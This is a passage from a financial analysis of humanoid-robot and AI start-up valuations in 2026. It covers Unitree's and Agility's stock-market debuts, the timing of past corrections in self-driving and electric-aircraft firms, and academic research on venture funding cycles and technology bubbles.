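The issue price isn't a neutral starting point either. Newly listed Chinese shares have risen by an average of 226% on their first day over the past three years, according to *China's robot champion rose 460%. Then it fell 45%* (Dina, 2026). A rise of that size would have taken Unitree to about 490 yuan, close to its price in mid-September. So the fall may mostly have reversed an unusually large first-day rise. Dong Baozhen, who chairs a Beijing asset manager, told Reuters that the issue price and the debut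 price couldn't both be right, and he thought the debut price was the wrong one.

Unitree's results supported both opinions. The company shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, and its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 49% higher than a year earlier. But its adjusted profit fell 53% in the first quarter, to about $6 million. Even at the issue price, the company was valued at 219 times its yearly earnings.

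Unitree's price is only indirect evidence about companies without sales. In mid-September the stock market valued it at about $31 billion, less than Figure's valuation, although Unitree had sold several times as many humanoids as Figure had built. Some of that gap may be justified. The US banned imports of new foreign-made robots in July, as *Unitree, China robot maker, surges in stock market debut amid AI boom* (2026) notes, which shuts Unitree out of a market that Figure can sell to. Figure's investors are also betting on a more capable robot. But Figure's price is less tested, because its shareholders have never all been free to sell.

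### Agility's first weeks

Agility Robotics, an Oregon company, makes a humanoid robot called Digit that moves goods in warehouses and factories. In June 2026 it agreed to merge with a SPAC at a valuation of $2.5 billion, according to ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026).

Agility's customers include Toyota and the logistics company GXO. It had only $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of nearly $140 million, according to Radar Digital's *Agility Robotics debuts on Nasdaq* (2026). The merger valued it at about 1,400 times its annual revenue, which makes it almost a pre-revenue company and a closer match for Figure than Unitree is.

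Agility says it also has more than $300 million of pre-orders for its next model, Digit 5. Those orders are conditional, and the robot won't be generally available until later in 2027 (Deutscher, 2026, *Humanoid robot maker Agility Robotics debuts on the Nasdaq after SPAC merger*).

Before the merger closed, the SPAC's shareholders redeemed $261.8 million, or about 61% of the money in its trust. That left about $164 million. Outside investors led by the electronics assembler Foxconn added $201 million, and an earlier round added $100 million (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*).

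The shares opened on 5 November at $11.26, above the $10 merger price, but had fallen to $6.94 by the afternoon of 18 November, according to FinancialContent's *Agility Robotics, Inc*. Shareholders who had redeemed for $10 plus interest then had at least 44% more than those who kept their shares. If Foxconn and the other outside investors paid the usual $10 a share, they had lost about $60 million on paper in two weeks.

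The merger valued the company at $2.5 billion, but at $6.94 a share it was worth about $1.7 billion, or 31% less. Nuro's valuation fell by about the same percentage, but that fall took 41 months to appear rather than 13 days. It is still far too early to say that investors have rejected humanoid robots, because many SPAC companies fell after their mergers regardless of what they made, and Joby's shares later recovered from a much deeper fall.

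Private investors were still paying high prices. Robotics start-ups raised $9.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than double the amount a year earlier, and 45 of them had become unicorns by early November, according to Institutional Investor's *Hedge Funds Embrace Robotics*. Most of those deals were probably under way before Unitree's shares fell, and all of the third-quarter deals came before Agility listed. But Agile Robots raised its $500 million at a valuation of $8.5 billion in November, the same month Agility's shareholders lost almost a third of their money.

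## When do valuations correct, and can it be predicted?

The table below gives the dates of corrections at ten companies from the earlier booms in self-driving vehicles, electric trucks and electric aircraft. The first five were private when their prices fell. Of the other five, four had listed and Archer had agreed to list. For Aurora, Embark and Joby, the peak is the valuation at which they listed.

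| Company | First large valuation | Peak | Correction | Months from peak | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argo AI | $7 billion, July 2019 | $12.4 billion, July 2021 | Closed, October 2022 | 15 | Backers stopped paying |
| Uber's unit | $7.25 billion, April 2019 | Same | Sold for $4 billion, December 2020 | 20 | Parent company cut costs |
| Zoox | $3.2 billion, July 2018 | Same | Sold for $1.2 billion, June 2020 | 23 | Ran short of money in the pandemic |
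| Cruise | $11.5 billion, May 2018 | $30 billion, January 2021 | Lost its permits, October 2023; shares soon down by more than half | 33 | Accident |
| Volocopter | $1.9 billion, 2022 | Same | Insolvent, December 2024 | Almost 36 | Missed certification date |
| Nikola | $3.3 billion, June 2020 | About $30 billion, June 2020 | Shares fell by half, September 2020 | 3 | Exposed video |
| Archer | $3.8 billion, February 2021 | Same | Merger price cut by a quarter, July 2021 | 5 | Investors lost interest in SPACs |
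| Aurora | $2.5 billion, February 2019 | $11 billion, November 2021 | Shares down almost 90%, end of 2022 | 13 | Market fall of 2022 |
| Joby | $6.6 billion, August 2021 | Same | Shares down two-thirds, end of 2022 | 16 | Market fall of 2022 |
| Embark | $5.2 billion, November 2021 | Same | Sold for $71 million, May 2023 | 18 | Ran short of money |

Nuro, which was also private, took 41 months to sell shares at a lower price. If Nuro is included, the median correction for private companies came 28 months after the peak, compared with 13 months for companies on or near the stock market. Every company in the table fell in value, so the table can't show how often valuations fall. Waymo is missing because its price has risen since outsiders first invested.

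By December 2026, Figure's $39 billion valuation was 15 months old. Argo closed 15 months after its valuation peaked, and the median gap for private companies is almost twice as long. So the lack of a down round at Figure is not yet much evidence that the price was right.

### What sets off a correction?

Some triggers affect a single company, such as an accident, a missed date, a claim shown to be misleading or a backer's withdrawal. They predict corrections poorly because similar events have had very different results. Cruise never recovered from its accident, but Uber's self-driving unit reached its highest valuation 13 months after one of its cars killed a pedestrian. Nikola's shares halved after Hindenburg showed that one of its videos was misleading, while Magic Leap's valuation rose after reporters showed the same about one of its videos.

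How soon a company needs money seems to matter more. Zoox, Argo, Embark and Volocopter all fell when they needed new funding and couldn't find it. Joby missed its 2024 launch date, as Volocopter did, but it had investors willing to fund the delay.

Other triggers affect many companies at once. Higher interest rates reduce the value of distant profits. When investors stop buying new listings, venture funds can't sell their holdings, so they have less cash to return to their backers, who then have less to put into new funds. The shortage can take years to reach start-ups, because a fund typically invests its money over one to three years after raising it.

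The two kinds of trigger often work together. A missed deadline does little harm when funding is plentiful, but it can close a company when investors are already looking for reasons not to invest.

### Does more money raise prices?

Gompers and Lerner (2000) report in *Money chasing deals?* that venture funds pay higher prices for start-ups when more money flows into the funds. The effect was strongest in the American states with the most venture capital activity, and it remained after controlling for stock-market prices and differences between companies.

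Venture funds might receive more money because start-ups have become more promising, which would raise start-up prices anyway. To separate the effect of the money from the effect of better prospects, Gompers and Lerner used the money going into buyout funds, which buy established companies, often with borrowed money. Pension funds and endowments tend to set aside one sum for all private investments, so when buyout funds raise more money, venture funds do too, for reasons that have little to do with start-ups. Gompers and Lerner found that start-up prices also rose at those times.

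Robotics start-ups raised more than twice as much in the third quarter of 2026 as they had a year earlier. If the result holds for robotics, the influx of money itself caused some of the rise in their valuations, and that part of the rise would disappear if the money did.

Heavy fundraising may also be a warning. Robinson, a finance professor at Duke University, found that when private equity funds raise a lot of money, their later cash flows and stock-market returns tend to be low. Venture funds' results also rise and fall with the market much more than those of buyout funds. But most of the variation in cash flows was specific to individual funds. Heavy fundraising is therefore a reason to expect poor returns on average, but investors can't use it to predict which companies will fall, or when.

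### Start-ups from busy years

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004. For each start-up, they counted how many others had received their first funding in the same quarter, then checked what had happened to the company by the end of 2010.

Start-ups from a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) had a 35% chance of bankruptcy, compared with 20% for those from a fairly quiet one (the 25th). But among start-ups that went public, those from the busy quarter were worth about $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

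A rough calculation shows how far the larger successes made up for the extra failures. The average start-up that listed was worth about $300 million. If the same share of surviving companies listed in both cases, the average value per start-up in the busy quarter, relative to the quiet one, was

(65% ÷ 80%) × ($354 million ÷ $300 million) ≈ 0.96.

The average start-up was worth only about 4% less, but the results were more extreme in both directions. Investors probably did worse than the 4% figure suggests, because they also pay more when money is plentiful.

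Part of the pattern arose because inexperienced investors rushed in and backed poor companies. But Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf also compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet quarters, and found that the same investors backed riskier companies when money was plentiful. Only experienced investors clearly got larger successes in return. The shift towards risk was even stronger when the extra money came from a good period for buyout funds, which suggests that having more money changed what investors were willing to try.

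A better test of the 2025 investments in humanoid start-ups than the number of failures is whether the surviving companies are worth enough to cover the losses on the rest. If dozens fail by 2030, that alone won't prove the investors were foolish.

### How a funding drought can feed itself

A promising start-up can also fail because investors expect other investors to stop funding it. *Financing Risk and Innovation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2017) presents a model in which this expectation is self-fulfilling, even though every investor is rational. In October 2008, during the financial crisis, Sequoia partner Douglas Leone told a colleague that any company without at least a year's cash was in trouble.

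Suppose a start-up needs $100 million a year, to use the numbers from their charts. Each year there is a 50% chance that another company buys it and a 20% chance that it fails. Otherwise the results are unclear and it needs another $100 million to keep going. A buyer pays $300 million if the start-up could raise more money instead of selling, but only $100 million if it couldn't, because it would then have little bargaining power. Investors require a return of 10% a year.

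If investors expect money to always be available, the start-up is worth $50 million more than the first investment costs, so they should fund it.

Now suppose that funding conditions can be good or bad, and that either has an 80% chance of lasting another year. In bad conditions, the expected price in a sale next year is

0.8 × $100 million + 0.2 × $300 million = $140 million.

A 50% chance of that price is worth $64 million today. The possibility that conditions improve and the start-up continues adds about $1 million. Investors therefore refuse to pay $100 million for something worth $65 million.

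If every investor expects the others to stop funding a start-up, they all refuse to invest, and the start-up can't raise money, as they expected. If they had all expected one another to keep funding it, they would also have been right, and the same start-up, with the same technology, would have been a good investment.

Investors' fear that funding may dry up also lowers the start-up's value while conditions are still good. The start-up is then worth $23 million more than the first investment costs, instead of $50 million.

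Some companies are safe because they would be good investments even in bad conditions. The most exposed companies need a lot of money each year and would sell for very little if that money ran out. Robot makers fit that description better than most software companies.

Giving the start-up several years' money at once would protect it, but investors would lose the valuable option to stop after bad results.

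A richer investor doesn't necessarily help either. Suppose an investor has $200 million, enough to fund the start-up for two years. If conditions are bad next year, the second $100 million will be a bad investment, so the investor won't make it. Other people can predict this, so the start-up is no safer. A syndicate fails for the same reason, unless its members can bind themselves to keep paying.

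Only an investor that could pay indefinitely would remove the risk. To pay $100 million a year indefinitely, an investor earning a 10% annual return would need $1 billion. Alphabet can easily afford this, which may help explain why Waymo survived several years in which its valuation hardly rose.

The model takes the switch from good conditions to bad as given, so it can't predict when a drought will start. But it shows how a company's value could fall suddenly without bad news about its product, and why such a fall would hit the most experimental companies hardest.

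### The fall of 2022

Interest rates set off the last big correction, which reached the stock market much sooner than private valuations. The SPAC companies had lost 62% of their value by December 2022, but down rounds didn't reach their ten-year high until 2025. The delay was probably largely because many start-ups had raised enough money in 2021 to put off their next round.

Many unicorns had still not raised new money by the end of 2025, but resale prices give a rough idea of how outdated their valuations were. The 59% discount in mid-2026 on companies that had last raised money in 2021 is close to the SPAC companies' 62% loss. This may be a coincidence, because the two groups contain different companies and the prices are more than three years apart. Still, private companies seem to have lost a similar amount of value, even though many never had a down round.

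### Could rational investors produce a boom and a crash?

*Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (Pástor and Veronesi, 2009) presents a model in which prices can rise and then collapse even if investors never make a mistake. At first, nobody knows how productive a new technology will be, so companies try it on a small scale. If it disappoints, the economy hardly suffers. Investors can also spread their money across other investments, so they don't demand a high return for the risk.

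Good results from a new technology raise expected profits and share prices. As more good results arrive, the whole economy becomes likely to adopt the technology. A later disappointment would then hurt almost everyone at once, and investors could no longer avoid the risk by diversifying. They therefore demand a higher return, which lowers the price they will pay. Eventually this outweighs the good news, and prices fall.

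In hindsight, the rise and fall in prices would look like a bubble, but investors could not have predicted it because they didn't know whether the economy would adopt the technology. Pástor and Veronesi found patterns consistent with this in American railroad shares, which fell more than other shares before and during 1857, and in internet shares, which reached their lowest point in 2002.

In a reply titled *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices Revisited*, Gutierrez and Ready (2026) cast serious doubt on this explanation. They ran the original model's code and found that prices collapse only in a simplified version, in which the whole economy decides on one fixed date whether to adopt the new technology. Just before that date, a small piece of good news can change the likely decision from "never" to "now", so the risk jumps.

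In the more realistic version, the economy can adopt the technology at any time, so risk grows gradually and prices keep rising. Pástor and Veronesi wrote that the two versions behave very similarly, but for the realistic one they reported the price-to-book ratio, which can fall while the price rises. Gutierrez and Ready could produce a crash in the realistic version only with assumptions they consider implausible.

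The dot-com crash doesn't fit the explanation well either. Internet companies' profitability fell sharply along with their share prices, whereas the explanation implies that the shares should have fallen while profits were still improving. And between October 2022 and December 2025, listed AI companies' share prices and profitability rose together.

Advisor Perspectives' *This is How the AI Stock Boom Plays Out* (2025) concludes from the work of Pástor and Veronesi that AI shares' price-to-earnings ratios will fall as the technology's economic importance becomes clearer. That could happen without a crash in share prices. If a company's profits triple while its ratio halves, its share price rises by 50%. The article also notes that the models don't predict when the boom will end or whether it will end badly.

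Another rational explanation, from an earlier study by Pástor and Veronesi, suits pre-revenue companies better. It relies on the fact that uncertainty about growth makes a company more valuable. Suppose a company is worth $1 billion and will grow by 10% a year for ten years. It will then be worth $2.6 billion. If growth is instead equally likely to be 0% or 20%, the average outcome is

($1 billion + $6.2 billion) ÷ 2 = $3.6 billion,

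which is 39% more, although average growth is the same. If growth then turns out to be zero, the company is worth 72% less than that average, and nobody has made a mistake.

Nobody knows whether Figure will sell thousands of robots a year or millions, so this effect could justify part of its price. It could also justify a collapse once the answer becomes clear, but investors can't use it to predict the answer.

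### How often do steep rises end in a crash?

The economist Eugene Fama argues that nobody has found a reliable way to identify bubbles before they burst. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) tested this on American stock-market data going back to 1926. It found 40 cases in which an industry's shares had at least doubled in two years and beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. Of these, 21 crashed, falling by 40% or more at some point in the next two years.

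They then repeated the test with different thresholds and with data from other countries.

| Rise over two years | Chance of a crash in the next two years, US | Chance of a crash, other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Any two-year period | 14% | 24% |
| At least 50% | 20% | 36% |
| At least 100% | 53% | 50% |
| At least 150% | 80% | 67% |

Investors still could not have easily made money by betting against these industries. After rising at least 100%, shares in the American industries returned 7% on average over the next year and 0% over two years, about the same as the market. Industries that didn't crash rose another 46% over two years, which offset the losses in those that did.

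Even correct predictions were often too early. In the cases that crashed, share prices rose another 30% in the five or six months between first doubling and peaking. German technology shares kept rising for 23 months after they first met the test in 1998. An investor who bet against them at that point might well have gone bankrupt before the bubble burst.

Greenwood and colleagues found that a crash was more likely when prices had become more volatile, companies had sold a lot of new shares, the rise had accelerated, or newer companies had gained more than older ones. Sales growth in the industry didn't distinguish the American booms that crashed from those that didn't.

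The 80% figure comes from only 15 cases, 12 of which crashed. Even if the cases were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%. The cases weren't fully independent, because several industries often rose in the same boom, as four technology industries did in the late 1990s.

The 80% doesn't apply to Figure. Its share price rose by far more than 150%, but the study covers whole industries of at least ten listed companies. A single company's price can multiply because it has succeeded at something its competitors haven't. The humanoid robot industry had no share index with two years of history in 2026, because Unitree had listed only in August and Agility in November.

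Humanoid robot companies seem to show two of the warning signs, since most are young and they have sold a lot of new shares. An investor could reasonably treat this as a reason for caution, but not as a measure of how likely a correction is.

### China's warning

In November 2025 China's main economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, warned of the risk of a bubble in humanoid robots. It said China had more than 150 companies making them and that too many similar machines could flood the market.

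Anyone who took this as a signal to sell would have sold too early. Unitree listed nine months later, and its private investors still had large gains even after its shares had fallen by half. Similarly, the economist Robert Shiller drew attention to high American share prices in December 1996, and prices doubled before they fell.

The agency may still be right about the industry. Its main concern was that too many companies were making the same thing. Most of the 150 could fail even if Unitree's shares never fall below their issue price. Dina reports that the Beijing asset manager Dong Baozhen believes all bubbles are doomed to burst, but that belief doesn't help an investor predict when.

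### Which technologies attract bubbles?

Most studies of bubbles look only at technologies that had one. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Goldfarb and Kirsch compared 58 major innovations from between 1850 and 1970, some with a boom and bust and some without. They tested their conclusions on 30 more recent technologies, including the internet and liquid crystal displays.

They identify four conditions that make a bubble more likely. The table applies these conditions to humanoid robots and to AI labs with no product on sale, such as Safe Superintelligence.

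| Condition | Humanoid robots | AI labs without a product |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about who will profit, and how | High; companies may sell or rent robots, to factories or homes | High; a lab may not have said what it will sell |
| Companies that depend on the new technology, with shares that investors can buy | Yes; Unitree and Agility listed in 2026 | The companies exist, but their shares are mostly private |
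| A story that many investors believe | Yes | Yes |
| Inexperienced investors | Yes, through listed shares and funds | Some, mainly through SPVs |

Humanoid robots therefore met the conditions more fully at the end of 2026 than a year earlier. AI as a whole scores even higher. Goldfarb gave it 8 on a scale from 0 to 8 in a WIRED interview quoted in *Heuristics for assessing how much of a bubble AI is in*.

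A weakness of the theory is that two of its four conditions, many inexperienced investors and a popular story, are also required for Goldfarb and Kirsch to call a boom and bust a bubble. It is therefore unsurprising that bubbles tend to meet them. Comparing technologies that had a boom and bust with those that didn't is more informative. Goldfarb and Kirsch also don't claim that the conditions guarantee a bubble, or that one can't happen without them.

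One of their cases is especially relevant to private companies. In 1879 the inventor Charles Brush lit a public square in Cleveland with electric lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and many of its competitors. They bought shares privately and mostly kept them, and no bubble followed. When a British company began to sell the same system in London, small investors could buy its shares on the stock exchange and had up to two weeks to pay. Electrical companies attracted about £7 million in the first five months of 1882, and share prices then fell sharply.

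The same company can have both investors like Cleveland's and investors like London's. Figure's investors look more like Cleveland's, since the company controls who can own its shares. But RoboStrategy's buyers, who were paying 2.4 times the reported value of its holdings in October 2026, look more like London's.

Private prices can rise quickly without inexperienced investors, though. In mid-1879 the National Bell Telephone Company struggled to sell its $100 shares even for $50. It then settled a dispute with Western Union, its most dangerous competitor, and within months it sold its last batch of shares for $600 each. Twelve investors owned more than half of the company. Goldfarb and Kirsch can't tell whether the buyers were speculating or responding sensibly to the settlement.

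### What share prices can't show about private companies

The crash statistics come from shares that investors trade every month, but a private company may go years without a new price. Applying the two-year limit for a crash to the six private companies with dated corrections, starting from each company's peak, would count Argo, Zoox and Uber's unit as crashes. It would miss the other three, Cruise, Volocopter and Nuro, because their corrections took more than two years to appear.

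Stock-market data also leave out companies that never list. If the weakest robot makers close while they are still private, an index of listed robot makers could rise even if most investors in the field lost money. When a listed company's value falls 40%, every shareholder loses 40%, but after the same fall at a private company, liquidation preferences may protect the newest investors from any loss.

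A falling stock market can still affect private companies, because it lowers the price at which they could go public. But each company's next official price depends largely on when it needs money. Safe Superintelligence had raised $7 billion by mid-2026 and has only a few dozen employees, so it might go years without a new price unless it spends heavily on computing.

Figure probably can't wait as long, because it has promised to spend far more on computing than it has in cash. Unless it can borrow most of the money or sell many robots, it will have to issue new shares at a price investors will accept.
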